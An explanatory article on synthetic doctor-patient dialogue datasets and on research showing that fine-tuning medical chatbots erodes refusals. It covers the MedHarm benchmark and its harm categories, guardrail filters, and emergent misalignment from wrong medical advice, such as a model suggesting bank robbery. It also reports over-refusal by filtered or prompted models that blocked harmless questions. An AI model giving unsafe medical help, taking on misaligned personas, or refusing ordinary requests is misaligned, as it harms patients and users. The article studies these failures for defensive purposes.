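# Misuse of synthetic medical dialogues to train medical chatbots without safety guardrails

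## What are synthetic medical dialogues and safety guardrails?

A synthetic medical dialogue is an invented conversation between a patient and a clinician. Language models now write most of them. Researchers publish thousands of these dialogues, mostly to train software that turns a consultation into a doctor's note, and sometimes to train chatbots that talk to patients. A guardrail is anything that keeps a chatbot from giving dangerous help, such as refusals and warnings learned in training, standing instructions from its operator, or a separate filter that checks messages. Training on dialogues can teach a model to talk like a doctor, but whether the resulting chatbot also has guardrails depends on which model its builder started from and what the builder added.

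### Degrees of synthesis

"Synthetic" covers a wide range of material. *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts* (Bedrick, Doğruöz and Nisioi, 2025) sorts datasets by what people and machines did to the text. Type 1 datasets contain real, unaltered conversations, such as the messages between patients and doctors that MedDialog took from a consultation website. Type 2 datasets contain real conversations that were altered, for example by swapping names or paraphrasing, but can still be matched to the originals. Type 3 datasets contain newly created conversations.

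Each dataset gets two grades, one for the human work and one for the machine work. MTS-Dialog, for which clinicians wrote conversations from short case descriptions, is Human Type 3 and Machine Type 1. A set of Arabic dialogues that a language model generated from role-played English ones is Type 3 for both. A dataset that a model makes up entirely from a prompt is Human Type 1 and Machine Type 3. Bedrick and colleagues found that these datasets grew more common after large language models became widely available in 2023.

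Even a Type 3 dialogue may derive from real patients' data, so the label "synthetic" does not indicate how far a dataset is removed from real medical records. One team in their survey had brief, restricted access to real consultations, trained a model on them, and then worked with the conversations the model generated. *EMSDialog* (2026) generates one emergency dialogue from each of 4,417 de-identified reports by a US ambulance agency.

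### Making a dialogue, step by step

NoteChat and MedSynth are two of the larger open collections in English, and they have opposite starting points. *NoteChat* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) starts with 167,000 existing patient summaries from case reports in medical journals. Its method has three stages.

1. **Planning.** Software picks out the medical terms in a case report, and a language model drafts a conversation around them. The program keeps only the order in which the terms came up, as a checklist.
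2. **Roleplay.** Two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, take the parts of doctor and patient. The instructions for each round name the terms to cover next, and the program strikes them off as they appear.
3. **Polish.** The model rewrites the transcript twice against ten rules from human experts. Technical vocabulary, for example, should come from the doctor, and the basic symptoms from the patient.

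Published figures for NoteChat's size differ. Wang and colleagues describe a release based on 167,000 case reports, but one of their tables lists 30,000 dialogues and another compares samples of 10,000. A later comparison in MedSynth lists NoteChat at 207,000. Five medical practitioners and ten lay raters ranked samples from NoteChat against dialogues that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written without NoteChat's three stages, and both groups preferred NoteChat's. The practitioners still objected that machine-written patients recite things no patient would say, such as exact dosages and scan findings.

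Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025) generated both the clinical notes and the dialogues in *MedSynth*. They counted diagnosis codes in some 800 million US insurance claims, took the 2,000 or so most frequent, and generated about five cases for each so that a few common complaints would not dominate the dataset. One copy of GPT-4o proposed a scenario with thirteen variables, and a second sent it back unless at least four variables differed from earlier cases with the same code and the medicine looked accurate and plausible. A third wrote the clinical note under the usual four headings (what the patient reports, what the examination shows, the assessment, and the plan), and a fourth tidied it. The model then wrote the conversation, using three role-played consultations as examples. A last pass added small talk and checked that the dialogue included every fact in the note.

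The resulting dataset has 10,035 dialogue-note pairs covering 2,001 codes. It received little medical checking, because the judge in the pipeline is a language model. Three medical professionals took part in the evaluation, but they compared notes by models trained on MedSynth with notes by models trained on NoteChat and did not grade the dialogues. The comparison was a 20–20 tie by majority vote. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues warn that their method "does not guarantee the medical correctness" of the text.

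Both teams wanted to reduce paperwork, since note-writing takes up a good part of a doctor's day and software could do more of it. NoteChat has a second stated use, training systems that converse with patients. Wang and colleagues tried this by training a version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, on the conversations so that it learned to produce only the doctor's lines.

### Why researchers invent conversations

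Dataset makers most often cite privacy law as their reason for using synthetic dialogues. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts the sharing of identifiable health records. Gonzales, Guruswamy and Smith (2023) write in *Synthetic data in health care* that researchers who want real records may have to sign a data use agreement (a contract on what the recipient may do with the data), get the full study protocol approved, go through ethics review and pay fees. Wang and colleagues say the law also keeps them from running real patient data through commercial models such as GPT.

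Doctor-patient conversations are scarcer than medical records, which clinics keep anyway. Clinics do not routinely record visits, as *ACI-BENCH*, a collection of role-played consultations, points out, and confidentiality makes the few recordings hard to share. The survey of datasets in *MedSynth* lists 802,000 real pairs of conversation and note held by the company Nuance, which outsiders cannot access. The open collections created by human authors or actors contain 57, 207 and 1,701 pairs. Data is scarcer still outside English and Chinese. Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, know of no public set of real, multi-turn consultations in any Indian language.

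Cost is another reason to use synthetic dialogues. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) attributes the high cost of collecting real dialogues at scale to privacy and ethical constraints. In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, Stolte and Fetzer (2026) generated 452 German conversations about sexual health for less than one cent each. They generated the patient's completed form before the conversation, so nobody had to label anything afterwards.

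### Realistic, correct, and safe to imitate

A synthetic medical dialogue can sound like a real consultation and still be medically wrong. In *Quality Assessment of Large Language Model–Generated Medical Dialogue for Clinical Vignettes*, Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 47 Japanese consultations, one per disease, and asked three internists to grade them out of seven. The dialogues scored well, with 5.9 for coherence and 5.6 for the accuracy of what the doctor said. But in the weaker ones, the internists found doctors who based a diagnosis on tests that nobody had mentioned doing, and a doctor who offered a cure for an incurable disease.

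Other clinicians have rated synthetic dialogues more highly. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025), three clinically trained raters scored 40 plastic surgery consultations generated by four models. The average scores were about 4.5 out of five or higher on every criterion, including accuracy and realism. GPT-4o was one of the four models, so the choice of model probably explains less of the difference in ratings than the subject and the grading scale do. All 40 simulated patients were women, a flaw that raters could not have detected by reading one transcript at a time.

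Synthetic dialogues can also be unrealistic. Shailya and colleagues used a language model to label each turn in NoteChat and in MTS-Dialog, the set written by clinicians. Doctors over-explained in 35% of their turns in NoteChat and 16% in MTS-Dialog. Patients answered with full confidence 82% of the time in NoteChat, 58% in MTS-Dialog, and 32% in real consultations in Telugu, an Indian language. Training on such synthetic data gives a chatbot few examples of patients who are vague about what they took and when.

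Even a realistic and correct dialogue may be a poor model for a chatbot. The doctor in the dialogue has examined the patient and can properly name a disease and prescribe a drug, which is the last step in NoteChat's plan for a consultation. A chatbot trained on the dialogue may do the same without having examined anyone. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a safety system for chatbots that answer patients, classifies diagnosing and prescribing without proper context as unsafe medical advice.

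### Base models, instruction-tuned models and fine-tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text from an enormous collection. It contains a lot of medical information because the collection does, but it hasn't been trained to be helpful or to decline requests. Given a patient's question, it may continue with an answer, more questions in the style of a web forum, or a paragraph from a drug leaflet.

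An instruction-tuned model, such as an everyday chatbot, is a base model that has been trained further to follow requests. Its developer trains it on many examples of questions with good answers, usually including some harmful requests for which the good answer is a refusal. The same parameters, the billions of numbers inside the model, produce both its refusals and all its other text.

Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It is part of what heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* calls "post-training", the refinement of a model for specific tasks after the main training. With medical dialogues, the process is roughly that the model receives a conversation up to the doctor's next line and predicts that line. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the real line more likely, and repeats this for the other lines in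 the file. Because the adjustment depends only on the match with the text, the model learns to give wrong advice or omit a warning as readily as it learns to give correct advice.

Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, run and retrain. If the builder starts from a base model, the chatbot learns to refuse requests only if the dialogues contain refusals. An instruction-tuned model already refuses some requests, but experiments are needed to show how much of that behavior survives fine-tuning. NoteChat used a chat version of Llama 2 and MedSynth used an "Instruct" version of Llama 3, both of which are instruction-tuned.

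### The layers of guardrail in a medical chatbot

A patient might tell a chatbot that she forgot this morning's blood pressure tablet and ask whether to take two tonight. This is an ordinary question, and a flat refusal would be a bad answer.

The first layer is the model's own training. A well-trained model declines to set a personal dose for a drug she has not named, the one part of her request that it cannot safely fulfil. It warns her that people should generally not double a dose to make up for a missed one, since two tablets together could lower her blood pressure too far. It also refers her to the leaflet in the packet or a pharmacist, or to urgent care if she has already taken both tablets and feels faint. The model learns to refuse, warn and refer from its training examples, so a model trained on different examples might approve the double dose.

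The next guardrail is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation, normally out of the patient's sight. It might tell the model to ask which medicine the patient takes, never to calculate an individual dose, and to give the number of a pharmacy line. It is easy to change, but it works only as well as the model follows it, and whoever runs the model can delete it.

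An outside filter is a program separate from the model. In the tests in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a classifier checks each question before it reaches the model and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, so the patient gets a standard refusal instead. The missed-dose question should pass. Filters vary considerably in what they catch. OpenAI's general moderation service blocked only 46% of the harmful medical questions in those tests, though it almost never blocked a harmless one.

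Some filters also determine what happens after a message is flagged. *ECHO* (2026), a health assistant, sorts risky messages by kind. It responds to signs of self-harm with emergency contacts, to an acute medical risk with advice to seek emergency care, and to a harmful treatment with a recommendation to see a physician. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) uses a fixed list of danger signs for patients recently out of hospital. If the woman with the missed tablet also mentioned chest pain, her message would go straight to a human clinician and no language model would reply. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), one model flags a message and another must confirm the danger before the system gives the chatbot a crisis protocol to follow. *CareGuardAI* checks the chatbot's answers as well as the user's messages. It scores each draft answer for risk, sends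 it back for rewriting if the score is too high, and hands the case to a fallback or escalation procedure if rewriting fails.

Developers combine these layers because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and describes safeguards in training, at deployment, and in monitoring after deployment. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can use all of these safeguards at once. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the safeguards trained into its parameters, such as refusals, warnings and referrals, and fine-tuning changes those parameters. The original standing instructions and filters don't come with the model, so the new builder has to set up others to have any.

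## How does training on medical dialogues weaken guardrails, and by how much?

A medical chatbot can end up without guardrails in two ways. Its builder may start from a base model, which has none, and teach it medicine without teaching it to refuse. Or the builder may start from an instruction-tuned model and fine-tune it in a way that weakens its refusals. The finished chatbots can look alike, but a builder who starts from a base model has to add guardrails, while one who starts from an instruction-tuned model has to preserve them. Measurements of the damage from fine-tuning range from about three to about sixty percentage points, though one study of 14 medical models found no consistent damage.

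### Starting from a base model

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* introduced MedHarm, a test made up of dangerous medical questions, and ran it on both kinds of starting model. Meta's base model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave unsafe medical content in reply to 59.7% of the questions. The instruction-tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did so for 1.6%. Nearly all of the safety users see in the Instruct version therefore comes from Meta's later training.

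Someone who fine-tunes the base model on medical text starts with an unsafe response rate of about 60%, and ordinary medical text does little to lower it. One medical model built on the earlier Llama 3 base model had a rate of 62.7%, which was 10.1 points worse than its starting point. Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, whose builders mixed safety examples in with the clinical ones, had a rate of 23.9%. In the paper's comparison, Aloe is the only model that fine-tuning made safer than its base model. However, its rate is still about fifteen times that of Meta's own Instruct version, so a hospital would gain no safety by choosing Aloe over Instruct.

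### What fine-tuning rewards

The other way to lose guardrails starts with the arithmetic of fine-tuning. Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. For one doctor's line in a dialogue, the loss is the average negative log-probability of each target word:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the words of the doctor's line in the file, and *p* is the probability the model gave each word, given everything before it. (Models actually predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) The lower the probability the model gave a word, the more that word adds to the loss.

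Suppose a patient who missed a blood pressure tablet asks whether to take two tonight. For simplicity, assume the model has only two possible replies, each counted as a single word. One is a direct answer, and the other is a cautious reply that begins with a question about which drug she takes. An instruction-tuned model might give the direct answer a probability of 0.05 and the cautious reply 0.95. If every example in the training file answers such questions directly, the initial loss on each one is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Training reduces this loss by making the direct answer more likely. When the direct answer's probability reaches 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. Because the two probabilities must add up to one, the cautious reply's probability has then fallen from 0.95 to 0.2, even though no example in the file marked caution as wrong.

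A few cautious examples change the result. If one in five doctors in the file answers this kind of question cautiously, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when the model gives the direct answer a probability of 0.8. Raising that probability to 0.99 would increase the average loss to about 0.93, because the loss on the cautious examples would be much higher. For questions like those in the file, the model therefore tends towards the file's mix of direct and cautious answers.

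The arithmetic applies only to questions like those in the file. A collection of ordinary consultations has no patients who want to poison a relative, so the loss never directly lowers the probability of refusing to help with that. Whether the model also becomes less likely to refuse such requests depends on how the training generalises, which can only be determined by experiment.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

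*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) first reported that refusals fade even when the training data are harmless. The paper examined Meta's open Llama models and OpenAI's paid service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmful examples weakened the models' safety training most, but common, benign datasets also weakened it, "though to a lesser extent", even when the user did not intend this.

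Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, repeated the experiment with medical data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams, and tested it with harmful requests from three standard safety tests. The model complied with 33% to 38% of the requests, depending on the test. They did not list the original model's compliance beside these results, but it was 7% before a separate training run on the same model. If that figure is comparable, training on exam questions alone raised compliance by 26 to 31 percentage points.

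The medical content of the training data seems to have had little to do with the weakened guardrails. The same model complied with 34% to 39% of the harmful requests after training on school mathematics problems, and with 35% to 40% after training on general instructions. Compliance was about twice as high, at 69% to 75%, after training on a small set of deliberately harmful examples. The safety tests covered all kinds of harmful requests, so the experiment shows that medical fine-tuning can weaken refusals in general, but it does not measure what the model would tell a patient.

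Asif and Amiri also suggest why unrelated training affects refusals. Earlier research found that refusing corresponds to a few directions in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Fine-tuning on any task shifts those activations, and part of the shift may fall along the refusal directions. In the run that began at 7% compliance, a measure of this overlap rose from 0.12 to 0.46 as compliance climbed to 41%.

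Asif and Amiri offer better evidence of cause than a correlation: when they penalised changes along the refusal directions during training, compliance rose only to 12%. When they trained on the exam questions, the same penalty held harmful compliance to between 4% and 5%, and exam accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 77.5%. A model can evidently learn to answer medical exam questions while keeping most of its refusals. However, much of the detailed analysis of activations comes from models that Asif and Amiri trained on harmful examples, so it is less certain that harmless medical text weakens refusals by the same mechanism.

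### MedHarm: measuring unsafe medical answers

MedHarm, which appeared in June 2026, tests medical danger directly. It has 1,100 questions in ten categories of 110 each:

- slow poisoning that looks like natural disease
- covert poisoning that escapes forensic detection
- deliberate overdose
- lethal drug interactions
- drugs for suicide or euthanasia
- anaesthesia for illegal organ harvesting
- illicit drug use and inducing dependency
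- chemical and biological weapons
- drugging for sexual assault
- harm to pregnant women and fetuses

Several language models drafted candidate questions. People with medical backgrounds removed the implausible, mild and duplicate ones and rewrote the rest. They rated 901 of the final questions as high or critical risk. Some questions are direct requests for harm, and others use role-play or fiction. About 40% have a professional framing, such as a toxicology report, to identify models that defer to anyone who sounds like a clinician. The team plans to release the questions only to qualified researchers.

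A language model graded every answer on four measures. The unsafe response rate is the share of answers with any unsafe medical content, even if partial or hedged. The actionable harm rate includes only answers with guidance concrete enough to follow, such as specific doses. Refusal adequacy measures whether a refusal prevents the harm and gives a reason, with half marks for a bare "I cannot help". Safe helpfulness measures whether an answer avoids dangerous detail and still offers something useful, such as a general safety principle and advice to see a doctor.

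The paper names the grader as GPT-5 in one place and the smaller GPT-5-mini in another. On 200 answers that people had also labelled, GPT-5-mini's labels matched theirs 91% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe and 88% of the time on whether it was actionable. That is good enough to tell 2% from 60%, but differences of a few points are less reliable.

The percentages below are for two families of similar size. Lower is better in the first two columns of figures, and higher is better in the last two.

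| Model | Type | Unsafe responses | Actionable harm | Refusal adequacy | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | general | 1.6 | 1.5 | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | medical | 4.8 | 4.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | medical | 23.9 | 19.4 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | medical | 61.2 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | general | 20.7 | 18.6 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
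| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | medical | 22.6 | 19.1 | 80.5 | 80.0 |

UltraMedical, an open medical model from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, answered unsafely about 670 times in 1,100, compared with about 18 times for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The worst category for both was anaesthesia for organ harvesting, where 92.7% of UltraMedical's answers and 11.8% of the Instruct model's were unsafe. The paper suggests that questions in this category share so much vocabulary with legitimate teaching on anaesthesia that general safety training misses them.

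The other medical fine-tune of the Instruct model reached only 4.8%, so medical training does not always severely weaken a model's guardrails. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* attributes the difference to the training objective but does not test that explanation. The test settings may also have lowered the figure, because the team limited some fine-tuned models to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and the others to 512, and a shorter answer has less room for dangerous detail. The paper does not make clear which models had the lower limit.

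The paper's totals also fit poorly with its claim that medical fine-tuning makes unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on. UltraMedical's unsafe answers were actionable 78% of the time, compared with 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model. On these figures, UltraMedical's main problem is that it gives far more unsafe answers.

### Which model did UltraMedical start from?

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* attributes the largest jump in this research, from 1.6% to 61.2%, to medical fine-tuning of an instruction-tuned model. That is correct only if UltraMedical started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If it started from the base model, fine-tuning raised the figure only slightly, from 59.7% to 61.2%.

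UltraMedical's developers have given conflicting accounts of whether they started from base models or instruction-tuned ones. For the versions built on Llama 3, the main text of *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) says that they fine-tuned the base models, but the appendix says that they continued from "instructed models". MedHarm tested a later version. Its information page, Tsinghua C3I Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical*, describes the foundation as "Meta's Llama-3.1-8B", which is the name of the base model, but the page's machine-readable header lists the Instruct version.

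The header is the more specific statement and describes the exact model that MedHarm tested, so the developers probably started from the Instruct version. If so, fine-tuning removed nearly everything that Meta's safety training had added, leaving the model within two points of the base model. That close match could be a coincidence, but it is also what we would expect if the header were wrong and the developers had started from the base model. Until they confirm which version they used, the sixty-point jump is not a reliable measurement of the effect of fine-tuning.

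UltraMedical's training data are better documented. Zhang and colleagues assembled about 409,000 medical prompts from ten collections. They classify five of the collections as synthetic, and those five supply about 214,500 prompts, or 52%. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo wrote all the answers used for fine-tuning. For multiple-choice questions, the team checked the model's choices against the answer key and discarded answers that stayed wrong.

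About half of the collection is multiple-choice questions, a fifth is questions about research papers, and the remaining 30% is open-ended instructions and dialogues. Refusing is never the right response to an exam question, so training a model on 200,000 of them gives it 200,000 examples of answering directly. Zhang and colleagues also added about 190,000 general-purpose examples to preserve the model's broader abilities.

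After fine-tuning, UltraMedical's developers used preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. For the Llama 3 versions, the general part of the preference data included a safety collection called UltraSafety. At least for these earlier versions, MedHarm therefore oversimplifies by grouping UltraMedical with models trained "without explicit safety constraints".

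But safety was a minor concern in the medical part. Zhang and colleagues had experts check a sample of the preference pairs for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the instructions described harmlessness as "generally always the case". Pairs in which both answers are harmless can teach a model to prefer accurate and useful answers, but very little about when to decline.

### A study of 14 medical models that found no consistent harm

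In April 2026, Nakao and Takemoto published a different result in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models, including the UltraMedical models, were safer than their counterparts, and the average violation rate across all 14 was 3.4 points lower. If medical fine-tuning had no consistent effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 45% of the time (*p* = 0.451).

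The near-zero average concealed large effects in opposite directions. Three other families of medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, broke the rules more often than their general counterparts. The small version of Google's MedGemma also did worse than its counterpart, but the large version did better. The sample was small, at fourteen pairs, and the pairs were not fully independent because models by the same developer share much of their training data. The result is evidence that medical fine-tuning doesn't always weaken guardrails, but it doesn't rule out that some training recipes weaken them badly.

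The two studies' results can be reconciled for Aloe and OpenBioLLM, but they conflict for UltraMedical. MedHarm found Aloe safer than a base model but less safe than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nakao and Takemoto found that Aloe did worse than its general counterpart, which was presumably instruction-tuned, since a base model could hardly have followed their instructions. Their finding therefore matches MedHarm's comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. OpenBioLLM did badly in both studies, with an unsafe response rate of 61.8% on MedHarm.

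Models answer MedHarm questions in writing, but Nakao and Takemoto had each model control a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The model received one of 270 harmful commands, such as to ignore a sounding emergency alarm, and had to either refuse or reply with a formatted instruction that used one of the robot's 11 skills. A medical model trained on exam questions might instead reply with a paragraph of reasoning and no valid instruction. The robot would then do nothing harmful, so the model could look safer than it is.

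To check that the models were not simply refusing everything, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote every command in a harmless form, and most models refused few of these. However, they counted only explicit refusals, so they would have missed a model that was willing to act but got the format wrong. Such formatting errors may explain UltraMedical's result. That is a guess, but counting the model's invalid instructions could test it.

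The studies also graded responses differently. MedHarm's grader checked for unsafe medical content, while Nakao and Takemoto used GPT-5.4 to decide whether a response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, which also cover privacy, discrimination and obedience to the law. A model that was careful about drugs could therefore still fail by showing a patient's records on a television. Nakao and Takemoto spot-checked 45 of the grader's decisions and found them consistent with their own, but did not measure agreement formally. Grading errors of a few percent could not turn a sixty-point deterioration into an improvement, so the grader matters here mainly because its definition of harm was different.

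The choice of comparison models is probably the biggest reason the two studies' results differ. On MedHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was almost perfectly safe, so models fine-tuned from it could hardly get safer but could get much less safe. In the robot study, each of the 17 Llama-family models violated an ethical principle in more than 60% of trials, with an average of 80.7%. When a general model already obeys most harmful commands, medical fine-tuning has few guardrails to remove. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that safety training carries over poorly from ordinary conversation to formatted commands.

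Those 17 models appear to include medical models fine-tuned from Llama, because Meta's own releases in the versions tested would not add up to 17. If so, UltraMedical also exceeded 60% in the robot study, close to its 61.2% on MedHarm. The two sets of results would then roughly match in showing that UltraMedical is unsafe, but differ on how safe the general Llama model was to begin with. With violation rates that high, there was little safety to preserve, which weakens Nakao and Takemoto's reading of UltraMedical's improvement as a sign that medical fine-tuning can preserve safety.

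A smaller comparison supports the view that medical fine-tuning does harm when the starting model is reasonably safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in Japanese with conversations that press for unsafe help over several turns. It includes two medical models, II-Medical-8B and II-Medical-32B-Preview, and the Qwen3 models they were built from. On a score where higher is safer, the smaller medical model scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for its starting model, and the larger scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. Both medical models come from one developer, so the results cover only one approach to medical training, at two sizes. However, their starting models are known, unlike UltraMedical's.

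### Adding guardrails back from outside

If a model no longer refuses harmful questions, its builder could add a filter that blocks them before they reach the model. The MedHarm team tested several such filters. Llama Guard, a small open filter from Meta, blocked 1,085 of the 1,100 harmful questions. It also blocked either 64 or 74 in 1,000 harmless clinical questions from a licensing exam (the paper gives both figures).

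Filtering sharply lowered unsafe response rates, even for the worst models. Llama Guard cut OpenBioLLM's rate from 61.8% to 0.1%. OpenAI's moderation service, which misses more than half of the harmful questions, cut it only to 34.0%. An effective filter can therefore make up for a model that almost never refuses harmful questions, as long as whoever runs the model keeps the filter on.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 on safe helpfulness without a filter and only 1.3 with Llama Guard screening the questions. The filter blocked nearly every question before the model could respond, and users received a stock refusal instead. Someone asking about an overdose would get no emergency advice and no suggestion to call anyone.

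The figure applies only to dangerous questions. More than nine in ten harmless questions got through, so a filtered chatbot can still be useful. But the model gained very little safety in exchange, since its unsafe response rate was already only 1.6% and fell to 0.1%. A filter makes more sense in front of a model like OpenBioLLM, whose safe helpfulness was only 37.6 without one. Even there, the test's stock message would serve people better if it included an emergency number.

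Standing instructions did much less. Nakao and Takemoto gave the 17 models with violation rates above 80% reminders to behave responsibly, before the conversation and after each command. The models' average violation rate dropped from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminders, the small MedGemma model refused 96.3% of harmless commands, up from 7.0%, which made it useless for controlling a robot. A reminder works only through what a model has already learned about refusing, so it is a poor substitute for refusals that fine-tuning has removed.

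### Dialogues, exam questions and the missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of synthetic medical dialogues. Asif and Amiri used only exam questions. More than half of UltraMedical's prompts are synthetic, but most of the collection is exam and research questions, and few prompts are conversations. Its clearest link to real consultations is about 31,000 prompts from ChatDoctor, a collection built from patients' questions to an online medical service, but GPT-4-turbo wrote new answers to them. The 14 medical models in the robot study were trained on various mixtures of data, and Nakao and Takemoto did not try to separate the effects of different data. *JMedEthicBench* uses conversations to test models, but the test format is not evidence of how II-Medical's developers trained their models.

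The evidence therefore supports the general claim that fine-tuning on harmless medical material can weaken refusals. Dialogues probably have this effect too, since mathematics problems weakened refusals about as much as medical exams did. But nobody knows whether dialogues weaken them more or less than other text does.

Training on medical dialogues could make a model less careful or more careful. The model may learn to diagnose and prescribe as confidently as the doctors in the dialogues. But much of what doctors say in a consultation is questions, and a model that learns to ask what a patient has taken, and when, may become more careful than one trained on exam answers. Some dialogues also contain warnings and referrals, which training reinforces as much as the rest of the text. Using real conversations instead of synthetic ones does not ensure safety. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM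 Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a language model rated only 27.68% of 100,000 answers from the consultation site HealthCareMagic as relatively safe.

Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They would fine-tune separate copies of one instruction-tuned model on synthetic dialogues, real consultations, exam questions and non-medical text of the same length, and ask each copy the same dangerous questions before and after. Adding a copy of the base model would distinguish guardrails that fine-tuning removed from guardrails that were never there. The training text would have to be medically sound, since deliberately wrong advice may do a different kind of damage.

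## What happens when the medical advice in the data is deliberately wrong?

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice learns to give bad medical advice, and it can also start to behave badly on subjects its training data never covered. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. They first reported it in early 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and bad medical advice has since become a standard way to produce it in experiments.

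Emergent misalignment is a different failure from the loss of refusals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, gave misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect, but the models' answers to harmless questions had changed. They worked mainly with bad financial advice. If bad medical advice has the same effect, the person at risk is a patient with an ordinary question rather than someone looking for a poison. A test made up of dangerous questions, such as MedHarm, could miss the problem.

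### Right and wrong answers to the same questions

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran the main experiment on health advice at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. It also wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each domain. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor. The subtle ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

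The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and then asked them 44 questions on subjects from politics to boredom. A grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. The copies trained on wrong advice all gave misaligned answers, at similar rates, and the copies trained on correct advice did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

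About ten of the 44 questions were about health, and on those a model trained on wrong health answers could have been repeating its training. That can't explain the whole result, because models trained on wrong advice about other subjects did about as badly.

Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Even if both kinds are equally harmful, subtle errors are the bigger worry in medical data because a reviewer is less likely to notice them.

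The correct answers serve as the control. Even harmless fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, so a researcher who trained a model only on wrong answers couldn't tell whether the errors caused the bad behaviour or whether training on any health questions would have done so. If a control model is trained in the same way on the same questions but with correct answers, a difference between the two models should come from the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained control models for 12 of the 13 datasets they studied and found almost no misalignment in those models.

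The comparison works only if the good and bad answers are otherwise alike. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, a misaligned model seemed to recover after only about 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. This result concerns recovery, not the original damage, but a mismatch in length or style could distort measurements of either.

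Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. Emergent misalignment therefore can't simply be the removal of refusals, since this version rarely refused harmful requests to begin with.

### Why bad advice affects other subjects

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 that had become more active. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether its behaviour got worse.

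The feature with the strongest effect, which the team named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Because the team changed the feature directly, these results are evidence that it causes misalignment rather than only correlating with it.

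Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious and sarcastic ones. When every answer in a training file is bad, strengthening one such character makes all of those answers more likely, which lowers the loss. The character also has a typical way of talking about money, power and other people, so the model's behaviour changes on those subjects too.

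Misalignment probably involves more than a single villain persona. Wang and colleagues found nine other features that influenced it, several related to sarcasm, and different datasets activated different combinations. Obvious errors tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while subtle errors activated one for understatement.

The format of the data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the directions in which different datasets push a model's activations, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In one model, bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. In another model, bad medical advice scored only 0.46 against a version of itself in a code format. Most bad-advice datasets pair a single question with a single answer, so consultations with many turns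 could have a stronger or weaker effect.

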